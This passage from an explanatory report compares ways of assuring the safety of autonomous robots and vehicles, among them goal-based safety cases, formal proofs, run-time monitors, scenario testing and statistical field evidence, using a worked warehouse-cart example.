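| Yes | Person | Keep speed | Collision |
| Yes | Clear | Keep speed | Collision |
| Yes | Clear | Slow down | Collision at lower speed |
| Yes | Person | Stop and wait | No collision with the person, but the cart may block the door |
| No | Person | Stop and wait | A following vehicle may hit the cart |
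| No | Clear | Keep speed | Safe |

The fifth row is easy to forget because stopping feels safe. None of the nine rows in Hawkins and colleagues' own extract for a mobile robot resembles it, but they include the idea in an example about a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who is not there.

The team then writes each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the environment and a decision: the cart is following its planned path, a person is in the doorway, and the cart keeps its speed. The team leaves out the cart's belief because it is only a possible cause. The first two rows therefore become one hazardous scenario, which the team must deal with whether the detector missed the person or the planner ignored a correct detection. Neither case fit easily into the fixed-requirements method, because no component had failed.

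The team will consider the door only if it is identified in stage 1. Hawkins and colleagues warn that listing "doors" is too coarse, because a laser sensor may not detect a translucent one, but also that too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Ten features of the warehouse with three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations. The team has to judge how much detail to include, and if it leaves the door out of stage 1, it has to rely on a reviewer, a simulation or field data to reveal the omission.

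### Stage 7: the cart on a wet floor

Suppose the cart's operating domain is a dry warehouse floor, but rain comes in through an open loading-bay door. If the wet floor halves the cart's braking deceleration to 1 m/s², a cart moving at 2 m/s takes 2.3 s and 2.6 m to stop. A person walking towards it covers 3.45 m in that time, so the cart would have to detect the person at 6.05 m, but the detection range in G2 is only 4 m. If the cart moves at 1.2 m/s, the required distance falls to 3.33 m.

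Slowing down is thus a reasonable response if the cart can detect that the floor is wet. Stage 7 requires the team to show how the robot detects the boundary of its operating domain. If the robot has no suitable sensor, it can use a substitute measurement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that estimates rainfall from whether its automatic wipers have switched to their rapid setting, which happens before the rain reaches the permitted limit. The cart could monitor wheel slip, but it would detect the water only after driving onto it. A switch on the loading-bay door would give earlier warning, but it would also slow the cart during every dry delivery.

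The team has to check that the robot recognizes the boundary of the domain when it approaches from inside, crosses, approaches from outside and re-enters. In each case, the robot may recognize the boundary too early, too late, mistakenly or for the wrong length of time. Without these checks, a cart at the edge of a puddle might switch rapidly between its two speeds.

Crossing the boundary can also involve a change of control. SACE's model has four states, depending on whether the robot is inside or outside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. Two of the twelve transitions between these states should never happen, because the robot would start operating autonomously outside its domain. One would occur if a worker steered the cart into the yard by hand and let go, and the cart resumed its route.

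Lastly, the team chooses a minimum risk strategy. The cart might creep to a dry aisle, or stop and call someone. Handing over control while the cart is moving looks unwise. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that car drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over, and a cart moving at 1.2 m/s would travel 42 m in that time. But stopping could be worse in front of a busy loading bay, so the right strategy depends on the building.

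### Trials, road vehicles and a ready-made argument

Other road-vehicle industry documents specify different parts of the safety case. BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), known as PAS 1881, sets out what the safety case for a British trial must contain. It covers operational safety, such as the route, safety-operator training, monitoring and permissions, and relies on other assessments for the safety of the vehicle's design. The organisation that runs the trial owns the case and must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

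BSI asks for a safety case in proportion to the risk and accepts that a test track may need less than a public road. A landowner, highway authority or insurer can still reject a case that complies. It is easier to argue that a trial is safe than that a product is, because a trained person can intervene during a trial. A cart's maker could use this approach for the cart's first weeks in a warehouse, while a supervisor walks behind it, but would need a different argument once the supervisor left.

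ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating these systems and monitoring them after deployment. It covers level 3 cars, which drive themselves in set conditions but may ask a driver to take over, and level 4 cars, which need no driver in those conditions. It does not apply to warehouse carts. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, it extends ISO 26262, the main road-vehicle standard for component faults, to vehicles that cannot fall back on a driver. ISO listed it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication.

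*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provides the most complete ready-made argument for users of UL 4600. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operating domain, and three branches support it. The first covers the organisations that build and run the vehicle, including their safety culture. The second is that engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously against known hazards, and the third is that the company deals properly with hazards it discovers in operation. The first nine levels of the template are public, and the full framework adds processes, evidence templates and checklists.

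The framework attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. Unlike evidence, which supports a claim and usually comes before an assessment, an indicator detects that the claim may be false. For A1, the cart could record how fast people approach it. If many run, the developer has to revise the argument, slow the carts or withdraw them. Indicators are a sensible answer to the problem that the world can change after someone signs any safety case. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, which helped to develop UL 4600 and advises developers, so their enthusiasm for the approach is to be expected.

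Developers can also combine these documents. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) take the claim-based case and guidance on autonomy functions, tool qualification and safety culture from UL 4600, and risk criteria, validation metrics and layered verification from ISO/TS 5083. The combination makes sense because UL 4600 requires an argument that risk is acceptable but does not set an acceptable level. Developers still have discretion, since somebody must choose the figures that go into the criteria.

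### Would two teams produce comparable cases?

Measured against the working definition of systematic, the five documents differ because each fixes a different part of the work:

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Where two cases would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Topics, and criteria for judging the case | Process, layout of the argument, acceptable risk | Headings |
| SACE | Process and its outputs, with suggested argument patterns | Acceptable risk, detail of the operating domain | Types of document |
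| PAS 1881 | Contents of a trial's case | How to argue each item | Headings, for similar trials |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Recommended process | How closely to follow it, since it is guidance | Main activities |
| Open Autonomy framework | Upper levels of the argument, with supporting processes | Risk criteria, details for each vehicle | Upper claims |

SACE comes closest to the definition for a robot like the cart. Two teams that followed it would each have a decision analysis and a minimum risk strategy, which an assessor could compare. Its completion criteria are weaker, because the team must show that it has "sufficiently" identified hazardous scenarios, and an independent reviewer may check them, but neither has a rule for when to stop. Hawkins and colleagues still describe fuller case studies and experiments as planned, four years after the first version.

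The guidance also contains small errors that would annoy an auditor. Stage 7 swaps the labels for the minimum risk strategy and its justification between the list of outputs and the instructions. The guidance's bibliography cites the 2020 edition of UL 4600, which is two editions out of date.

The Open Autonomy framework would produce the most similar diagrams, since both teams would start from the same upper claims. The similarity is partly superficial, because two teams could copy all nine levels and then disagree about the crouching worker at the tenth. Cases written under UL 4600 may look nothing alike, but an assessor can compare them topic by topic. The topics are probably more useful than matching diagrams for finding missing hazards, as long as the prompts suit the robot. None of the five documents guarantees that two teams would find the same hazards in the cart's warehouse.

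### Choosing an easy argument

The obvious objection to goal-based standards is that the developer decides what it has to show, so a weak argument could still look tidy in a diagram. The cart's maker could claim only that the cart is no more dangerous than a forklift with a human driver, which is a low standard in a warehouse with a poor accident record. It could exclude people who are running from the operating domain because the site rules forbid running. Or it could dismiss a prompt about crouching workers because staff have been told not to crouch in the aisles.

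There is no agreed definition of "safe enough" to prevent the first of these moves. Hawkins and colleagues describe a public consultation by the British Law Commission in which none of three proposed standards for a self-driving car won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and safer than the average driver.

Defenders of UL 4600 reply that the developer has less freedom than this suggests. The developer must cover the required topics, so it cannot write only about the brakes, and the prompts force it to consider dangers it would rather leave out. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that companies "only have to do the stuff that matters", but an assessor can ask why the developer thought crouching workers did not matter. Without the prompt, the omission might have gone unnoticed.

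This reply addresses missing topics better than it addresses poor answers. A prompt can make the developer write about crouching workers, but two trials with people in bright clothing would still be weak evidence, and under UL 4600 the first people to judge those trials work for the developer. An independent assessor with the authority to examine technical substance would help more than another fifty prompts. So would a performance indicator that tracks whether a convenient assumption holds. If the developer argues that nobody crouches in the aisles, the assessor can ask it to review a month of the cart's video and count the people who do.

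## The view that behaviour should be proved or enforced at run time

A month of video shows only what happened that month. Specialists in formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a design has a stated property) want evidence that also covers events nobody has recorded. They would prove that the cart's software cannot command a dangerous movement. Where they cannot prove this, they would add a run-time monitor, a simpler component that overrides the cart when it is about to break a safety condition.

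Software can fail on combinations of events that testers never try. Suppose the cart's controller handles eight messages, such as "door open", "person detected" and "load secured", which can arrive in any of 40,320 orders. A test team might try fifty of them, and would probably miss a bug that appears in only one of the others. A proof covers every order in the model, including those nobody thought of. A run-time monitor limits what the cart can do even if the software that chooses its route is wrong or too complicated for anyone to analyse.

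### Three ways to prove something about the cart

In model checking, an engineer describes the software as a set of states and the steps between them, and a tool explores every state the software can reach. A property for the cart might be that whenever the controller receives "person detected", it commands the brake within two time steps. The tool either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a list of steps that shows an engineer how a violation can happen. The main difficulty is the number of states. Thirty on/off signals have more than a billion combinations, so engineers have to simplify the model.

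In theorem proving, an engineer derives the property by logical steps and a program checks each one. The reasoning uses symbols instead of a list of states, so it can cover infinitely many speeds and distances. For the cart, the theorem would be that the cart never touches a person while it is moving, provided that its speed is at most 2 m/s and braking starts at the calculated distance. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) presents a proof of this kind for robots that drive in circles or spirals or spin on the spot. The property, called passive safety, applies only while the robot is moving, so the theorem still holds if the cart stops and a worker walks into it. A stronger property, passive friendly safety, also leaves the other party enough room to stop, which would matter for a forklift.

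Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities to the steps and calculates how likely an outcome is. For the cart, it might calculate that the probability of striking someone during an eight-hour shift is below one in a million. The result depends on the probabilities engineers enter, such as how often the detector misses a crouching worker. If the true miss rate is ten times the assumed one, the calculated risk could be ten times too low. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found a noticeable increase in the use of probabilistic methods and in formal synthesis, where a tool generates the controller from its specification.

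All of these results are about a model, and a proof about a poor model is worth little. In *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*, Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) built a case for a mobile robot in three versions. The first model has one variable, which records whether the robot has caused harm, and one movement, which changes nothing. The proof that this robot never causes harm is correct, but they admit it is far from compelling. The second version adds locations that other objects may occupy, and the third adds planned routes and emergency braking. At each step they prove that the earlier safety guarantees still hold.

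Even the last version assumes that nothing enters the space the robot needs to brake. A separate argument, perhaps based on experiments, is needed to show that the model matches a real robot, and Gleirscher and colleagues leave this out of scope. They do prove that the robot gets closer to its goal when a clear path exists, which is a sensible addition because a robot that never moved would pass most safety proofs.

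### Evidence from written requirements

Few robot developers employ anyone who can write these proofs. Yan and colleagues have built a set of tools that reduces the expertise they need:

1. An engineer models the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots in which every symbol has a precise mathematical meaning.
2. The engineer rewrites each requirement in controlled English, using one of nine templates.
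3. The software turns each requirement into a formal statement, using eleven matching templates.
4. One of three existing tools checks the statement against the model: FDR for sequences of events, PRISM for probabilities, or the theorem prover Isabelle.
5. The software records the result in the safety case, next to the claim it supports.

They tried this on four robots, with twelve formal statements in all:

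| Robot | Tool | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | PRISM | The chance of an empty battery at each office is below 0.5; the robot makes more than eight moves on average before the battery is empty; it can avoid getting stuck |
| Painting robot | FDR | The voltage follows its setting; the setting and the control signal drop to zero when the power supply is off; the software can reach its normal operating state |
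| Underwater vehicle | Isabelle | The software that enforces safety limits never deadlocks |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | FDR | The software answers requests for images; it can reach its planning step; the planning software never deadlocks or loops endlessly |

An auditor can follow the links from a claim to its requirement and result, and rerun the check. Where other researchers had already written formal statements by hand, the generated statements gave the same verdicts.

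A reviewer still has to read the requirement as well as the result. PRISM examined 643,972 states and confirmed that the mail robot met its battery requirement at all eight offices. But a robot that was certain to run out of battery at one of the offices, with a one-in-eight chance at each, would also meet that requirement.

The templates need similar care. One states that when a first event occurs, a second "shall also be seen". Yan and colleagues explain that the check for a close variant does not force the second event to happen. If the cart's engineers used this template for "person detected" and "brake", a controller that froze after detecting a person could pass unless they also checked for deadlock. A template with a deadline would catch the fault.

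Mistakes can also be hard to spot in formal notation. The formal definition for the painting robot's voltage setting ends by referring to a different requirement. As printed, it would check the setting only at the first power failure. This may only be a mistake in the figure, but a reader would have to know the notation to notice it.

Apart from the checking itself, the automated steps take less than a second. The manual steps take longer, starting with building the model. Putting a requirement into a template then takes 5 to 10 minutes, but saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing a formal statement and 1 to 2 minutes of updating the safety case. On those figures, the first pass takes about as long with or without the template, and engineers save time when they repeat the checks after a change. If a check fails, an engineer has to look for the counterexample in the underlying tool. Engineers also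 still have to enter Isabelle's results into the safety case by hand. The largest of the four models has only 25 states and 35 transitions in its diagrams, and Yan and colleagues accept that they have not yet shown the method working at industrial scale.

### A farm robot, from hazard list to monitor

In *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) follow one robot from its first hazard analysis to its operation. The robot treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet (UVC) light, which can injure people's eyes. The team used HAZOP and a risk model to find the most serious scenarios, and singled out one in which the robot, while moving between rows, fails to detect a person who enters the danger zone.

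The team then modelled the robot, its detector and the people around it in RoboChart, and used PRISM to estimate the chance that someone would be exposed to the light. From this work they set a minimum accuracy of 70 per cent for the detector, which reached 94 per cent in indoor tests. They also specified what the robot's safety controller must do when it learns that someone is nearby:

| Zone | Trained person | Untrained person |
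|---|---|---|
| Green | Sound an alert | Sound an alert and slow down |
| Yellow | Sound an alert and slow down | Turn off the light and stop |
| Red | Turn off the light and stop | Turn off the light and stop |

FDR confirmed within seconds that the modelled controller always completes the right response within two time units. To check the robot during operation, the team wrote requirements in structured English in a tool called FRET, and a second tool, OGMA, turned them into monitoring code. When a monitor detects an actual or potential violation, it can halt the robot or raise an alarm. The team also plans to use near misses from the field to correct its models. Adam and colleagues cite a survey by Azaiez and colleagues, which found that only 8 per cent of relevant papers combine model checking before deployment with verification during operation.

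The FDR proof starts when the controller receives a detection. If the camera misses a person, the controller receives nothing and does nothing, as specified. A wrong classification can be just as bad, because if the camera takes an untrained visitor in the yellow zone for a trained worker, the robot slows down and sounds an alert but leaves the light on. The proof also assumes that detections arrive no more than once per time unit, which might not hold if two people step out from behind the plants together.

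### A monitor for the cart

The usual design for run-time enforcement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001) and traces through aircraft flight control and spacecraft. On the cart, a complex controller, perhaps a learned one, would choose the route and speed. A simple checker would compare the distance to the nearest object with the distance the cart needs to stop safely. When the difference became too small, the checker would hand control to a fallback that applies the brakes.

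Engineers then have to verify only the checker, the fallback and the switch between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design because checking a learned system beforehand cannot guarantee that it will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. The checker should also differ from the software it monitors, since a second copy of the route planner would have the same faults as the first.

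Take a heavier cart than the one in the earlier examples. It moves at 2 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and slows at 1 m/s², while a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s:

- Reaction distance: 2 × 0.5 = 1 m
- Braking distance: 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 m, which takes 2 s
- Distance the person walks in those 2.5 s: 1.6 × 2.5 = 4 m
- Required separation: 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 m

For cart speed v, reaction time t, braking rate b and walking speed V, the required separation is vt + v²/2b + V(t + v/b). The braking terms are the same as those in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*.

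The checker must start the fallback while the gap is at least 7 m. Even this leaves no margin, because the person reaches the cart just as it stops. If the checker measures the gap only every 0.1 s, and the 0.5 s does not already include that delay, the gap can shrink by another 0.36 m between measurements, so the threshold should be at least 7.36 m.

### A short-sighted sensor and a slippery floor

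Suppose the scanner has a range of 10 m on its data sheet but detects a person in dark overalls only at 5 m. The checker starts the fallback as soon as the scanner detects the person, which is 2 m too late. The person and the cart collide about 1.5 s later, with the cart still moving at almost 1 m/s.

Now suppose the scanner works but oil on the floor halves the braking rate to 0.5 m/s². The cart needs 5 m and 4.5 s to stop, and the person covers 7.2 m in that time, so the required separation rises to 12.2 m. If the checker triggers braking only when the gap is 7 m, the cart hits the person at about 1.2 m/s.

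The proof is correct in both cases. It establishes that the cart stops in time if the scanner can detect a person at 7 m and the floor allows braking at 1 m/s², but one of those conditions no longer holds in the warehouse. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every number the proof assumes, with the measurement behind it. The cart can check some of these numbers itself. For example, it can measure its deceleration at every stop and lower its top speed if the value falls below 1 m/s². A reduced sensor range is harder to notice, because the cart has no record of the people it failed to detect.

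### Needless stops

The cart would hardly move if the checker guarded against this by assuming the worst about everything. Even with the 7 m threshold, a worker packing boxes 5 m ahead would stop the cart, because the checker must allow for her walking towards it. On a floor that allows braking at 2 m/s², the cart needs a separation of only 4.4 m, so a checker that assumes 1 m/s² intervenes 2.6 m too early. Adam and colleagues warn that unnecessary stops waste energy, reduce output and erode trust. A site manager frustrated by these stops may also ask for a shorter threshold.

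*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for path-following mobile robots. A monitor can let the complex controller operate only within the region from which the fallback can safely recover, and engineers often certify a smaller region than the true one. The paper's system calculates the region during operation for the current conditions and switches between several fallback controllers. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and when the complex controller had learned by imitation.

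The cart could use a gentler fallback than stopping in the middle of the aisle. At 1 m/s it needs a separation of only 3.4 m, so the checker could start braking at 7 m and release the brakes once the cart has slowed to 1 m/s, if the person is still more than 3.4 m away. The cart would then creep towards the worker with the boxes. Someone would have to verify this extra rule, and a checker with twenty such rules is no longer simple.

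### Perception without a specification

Proving that a component is correct requires a written definition of "correct". For a brake controller, one sentence is enough, but nobody can define a person in pixels for the cart's detector. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a vehicle that recognises a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. A safety poster on a warehouse door might mislead the cart in the same way.

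Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, and they hold a competition for the proof tools. But the properties are usually narrow, for example that slightly brightening a particular picture does not change the network's answer. A detector could have this property for every picture in its test set and still miss a worker crouching in a pose absent from those pictures.

A monitor avoids the problem if its sensor measures the distance to anything solid, but it will also stop for cardboard boxes. In some newer designs, the learned and simple parts share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this for perception, and describes an earlier design in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. An assessor should ask which way the information flows, because a checker that relies on the learned detector's labels is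 no longer independent of it.

### A fallback that has to keep its balance

Braking is a good fallback for a four-wheeled cart, but a walking humanoid falls over without power, so it needs a fallback that keeps it upright. Existing standards assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

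Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to locate the gap precisely, using a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace with a light curtain across the open side. When someone crosses the curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to stand still. In a Siemens reference design with similar parts, detection and evaluation together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is good enough for PL e. The reference design then cuts the power, whereas the humanoid relies on its own balance software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating. Nobody has a failure rate for that last step, so the rate for the whole function can't be calculated, and Ding and colleagues don't claim PL e for the complete system.

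A humanoid also cannot stop safely from some postures. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency stops from many moments in a task and recorded whether the robot ended up standing. They concentrated on borderline postures, since most stops succeed and are of little use for training. They then trained a neural network to predict the chance of success, so that the robot can start its fallback before it reaches a posture from which stopping would fail. They also tried the network on a real G1.

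The developer chooses how high the predicted chance of a successful stop must be. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the monitor would accept a posture from which one stop in 20 fails, even if its predictions were perfect. A higher threshold would interrupt the work more often. The monitor is also a learned component, trained for a known task in a known place, so it lacks the simplicity that made a checker easy to verify. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this monitor, describe its output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

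### Eleven projects compared

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* compares eleven projects by the techniques their engineers used, the evidence they obtained and the problems that remain. These seven are the most relevant here:

| Project | Techniques | Evidence | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that grasps space debris | Proofs about the software, run-time monitors, simulation, physical tests | Formal requirements, proofs, detection of deliberately introduced faults | Carrying results from simulation to hardware |
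| Simulated warehouse robots | Run-time monitor, simulation | Checks of the distance between a gantry robot and a person | Moving from a benchmark to a real factory |
| Underwater inspection vehicle | Verification of neural networks, analysis of the whole control loop, run-time monitors | Analysis of the learned parts and of the vehicle's behaviour | Uncertain surroundings that the vehicle can only partly observe |
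| Domestic assistant | Model checking of decisions | Verified rules, including rules that users add | Varied users and changing homes |
| Fire-fighting drone | RoboChart models, simulation, generated tests | Comparison of the drone's behaviour with its model | Uncertain perception, approval to operate |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Model checking of programs, run-time monitors, simulation | Monitoring, with separate and redundant safety systems | Showing that the assurance is acceptable to the sector |
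| Robot that hands table legs to a person | Formal verification, simulation, physical experiments | Cross-checks between methods | Extending the approach beyond narrow tasks |

Most of the open problems lie outside the models. The engineers could usually prove something about the software's decisions but had difficulty showing that the sensors, surroundings and people matched their assumptions. In the debris project, the limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation. There is also no agreed way to combine a proof, a monitor's log and a hundred physical trials into one level of confidence.

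The project with the table legs suggests a practical way to combine these methods. Before the robot lets go, the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure all have to be right. The engineers analysed the handover formally, simulated it and tested it with a real robot. Whenever one method exposed a mistake, they could correct the models or requirements used for the others.

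## The view that safety should be measured in tests and operation

A trial with a real robot can expose an assumption that nobody knew they had made. Some engineers conclude that the only figure worth having is how often the robot harms people, and that all other evidence only predicts it. A performance level leaves out a detector's misses, a safety argument may leave out an automated door, and a proof may assume a dry floor, whereas a site's collision count includes collisions from any cause.

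Counting can also settle disputes between experts. If two engineers disagree about whether crouching workers matter, a year of records from a hundred warehouses will probably show which of them is right. But a good robot rarely hurts anyone, so it takes a long time to learn much from the count.

### Three divided by the hours

Suppose the carts cause harmful events at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

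- e^(−λn) = 0.05
- λn = ln 20 ≈ 3
- λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 3,000 hours without a harmful event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about one event per 1,000 hours. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the percentage means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no harmful events in those hours would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound.

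Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour therefore requires 3 × 10⁷ event-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year would take six years to accumulate them. If one harmful event occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, or nine and a half years.

The fleet also has to be much safer than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is exactly 10⁻⁷, it will average three events in those six years and have only a 5 per cent chance of having none. With a rate ten times lower, that chance is 74 per cent. Measurement works far better for frequent, minor harm. The same fleet could support a claim of at most 10⁻⁵ bruises per hour in 22 days.

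In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call it an "approval trap" when a company builds a vehicle first and then relies solely on driving it to show that it is safe. The company needs a large fleet and many years, and people have to share the road or the warehouse with the fleet before there is evidence of its safety.

### Constant rate, representative use, unchanged software

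The rule of three relies on a Poisson model, in which events occur independently and their expected number grows in proportion to the hours. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for performance limitations, uses the same model in a worked example on automatic emergency braking, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. A cart can easily break the assumption of independence, for example by passing the same dim corner 200 times a day, since most of those passes repeat one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent, and finds that failures in a row require more additional testing than isolated ones.

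The hours also have to be logged in conditions similar to those the claim covers. Six years of night shifts with two people in the building would provide little evidence about safety on a day shift with forty.

Software updates cause the most trouble because test evidence has to come from the same version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. If the cart's maker releases new software every month, the fleet of 1,000 collects about 417,000 hours on each version. The upper bound then never falls below 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 72 times the target. On a strict reading of the requirement, even an update that only repairs a fault resets the count to zero. Some inspectors read it nearly this strictly. TÜV Nord's *How do you test an automated bus* describes a shuttle whose permit specifies one dataset by date and time, and any adjustment may require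 a new evaluation.

Betschinske and colleagues looked for ways to shorten road testing and judged each one partly on whether engineers could quantify the saving. Several were promising, but all had gaps, and none could fully replace field tests. The car supplier Continental funded the work and would have gained from a shortcut, which makes the negative finding more believable. In a draft of ISO/TS 5083 that Betschinske and colleagues quote, the appropriate amount of road testing is about the same for level 3 cars as for level 2 cars, which a driver supervises constantly. That amount is affordable, but it is hard to see why it would be enough when the driver may look away.

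### Choosing the situations

Most of a cart's hours pass in empty aisles. In scenario-based testing, engineers skip those hours and stage the situations that could go wrong. If someone steps out from behind the racking once in 500 hours, a team that stages this 100 times in a week avoids waiting 50,000 hours to see it as often in normal operation.

Germany's VVM project, which Bosch and BMW coordinated with government funding, developed a full method for driverless cars in cities. Its position paper, VV Methods (2024), builds on an earlier project called PEGASUS. In outline, the method works like this:

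1. The team describes the operating domain with a limited set of "core scenarios". Each is a type of traffic situation with a range of values for details such as speed and distance.
2. It looks for hazards in these scenarios and decides how the vehicle should behave in them.
3. It tests the parts, the complete system and the vehicle against the same scenarios, in simulation wherever possible, and then on proving grounds and roads.
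4. It compares the estimated risk with the acceptable risk and adds safety measures until the estimate is low enough. The project calls this loop the Risk Management Core.
5. It drives in the real operating domain to check that no situation turns up that the core scenarios fail to cover.
6. It assembles the results into a safety argument, starting from a GSN pattern.

The fifth step is the answer to the objection that nobody can list every situation, but it is a measurement, so the rule of three applies. If 3,000 encounters between carts and people all fit the core scenarios, one encounter in 1,000 could still be of a new kind. At that rate, a cart with 20 encounters an hour would have a new kind of encounter about every 50 hours.

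VV Methods says early on that its approach can "convincingly prove" a vehicle's safety. In its later chapters, which are more modest and more useful to an assessor, it concedes that testing every combination of critical factors would exceed any realistic budget, and that repeating all the work at every update would make the product uneconomic. There are also still no methods for adding up the risks of separate scenarios into one figure for the whole operating domain.

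The missing sum is a serious gap, because a list of passed scenarios doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose the cart fails once in 1,000 attempts in a scenario that occurs once a year, and once in 100,000 attempts in another that occurs 20 times an hour. The first scenario looks a hundred times worse in the test report. Over 5,000 hours of operation, though, the cart will fail about once in the second scenario and almost certainly not at all in the first.

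### Checking the simulator

TÜV SÜD's *VVMethoden Verifikations und Validierungsmethoden* explains that VVM uses simulation to identify the most critical situations and concentrates real-vehicle tests on those. This is efficient if the simulator identifies the critical situations correctly. If its camera model overestimates how well the camera detects people in dark overalls, it will rate situations involving them as easy, and the test team will never stage those situations. Some physical tests should therefore cover situations that the simulator rates as harmless.

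Werling and colleagues, who describe the framework behind BMW's first level 3 car, compare selected simulated cases with what the actual vehicle does, a method called back-to-back testing. Engineers can also run the car's real software in a virtual world, after adding the kinds of error that sensors make to the simulator's perfect data. Werling and colleagues advise restricting developers' access to the validation data, since developers who can see it will end up fitting the software to it, even without meaning to.

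Agreement in a few trials is also limited evidence. If the simulator predicts the cart's stopping distance to within 5 cm in all of 60 braking trials, it could still be off by more than that in up to 5 per cent of similar situations. If all 60 trials took place on a dry floor, they do not validate the simulator for a wet one.

### Near misses

Near misses, such as hard stops and close passes, happen much more often than injuries. If there were 1,000 near misses for every injury, the fleet would collect as much information from near misses in about two days as from injuries in six years. Safety performance indicators, which Wagner and Carlan attach to the claims in a safety case, often track near misses for this reason.

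However, somebody has to estimate the ratio of 1,000, and a software update can change it. If hard stops fall by half after an update, the cart may have become better at predicting people's movements, or it may have stopped detecting some people. The cart's own log looks the same in both cases, so the site needs an independent record, such as ceiling cameras that measure how close people and carts come to each other.

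The company also needs to decide beforehand how it will respond to an indicator. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre (a fallback to a safe stop) in the customer fleet. Under set criteria, the company must shut the system down on any stretch of road where these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly. They report that BMW's cars are performing as expected but give no figures, so a reader cannot tell how close any indicator came to its limit.

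### Starting from what engineers already know

Engineers have some evidence of how the carts behave before they put a thousand of them into operation. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the operating record, but they normally need a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer can rarely justify more than a partial statement such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻³". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior distribution that fits the partial statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

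For the cart, suppose the engineers have some confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour, and want 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁷. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ if they are right and just over 10⁻⁷ if they are wrong. The fleet of 1,000 then needs this many event-free hours:

| Confidence beforehand | Event-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
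| 50% | 33 million | 6.5 years |
| 80% | 17 million | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 1.7 years |
| 95% | None | None |

The last row is correct, but it is rather alarming because it means that a team that starts out confident enough has nothing left to demonstrate. An assessor should therefore spend more time on the source of the figures in the first column than on the fleet's log. Ninety per cent might be fair if nine of the firm's ten earlier carts met a similar target, but it would be hard to defend for a new type of robot.

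The same methods partly address the problem of updates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys work that carries evidence from one software version to the next, assuming that the change is an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. For the cart, this could mean deploying 20 machines in one building before deploying 1,000 in 50 buildings. Starting small would be sensible even without the mathematics, because it limits how many people are exposed to an unsafe version. The assumption of improvement is harder to accept, because the assessor is usually trying to find out whether the new version is better.

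### How BMW calculated the remaining risk

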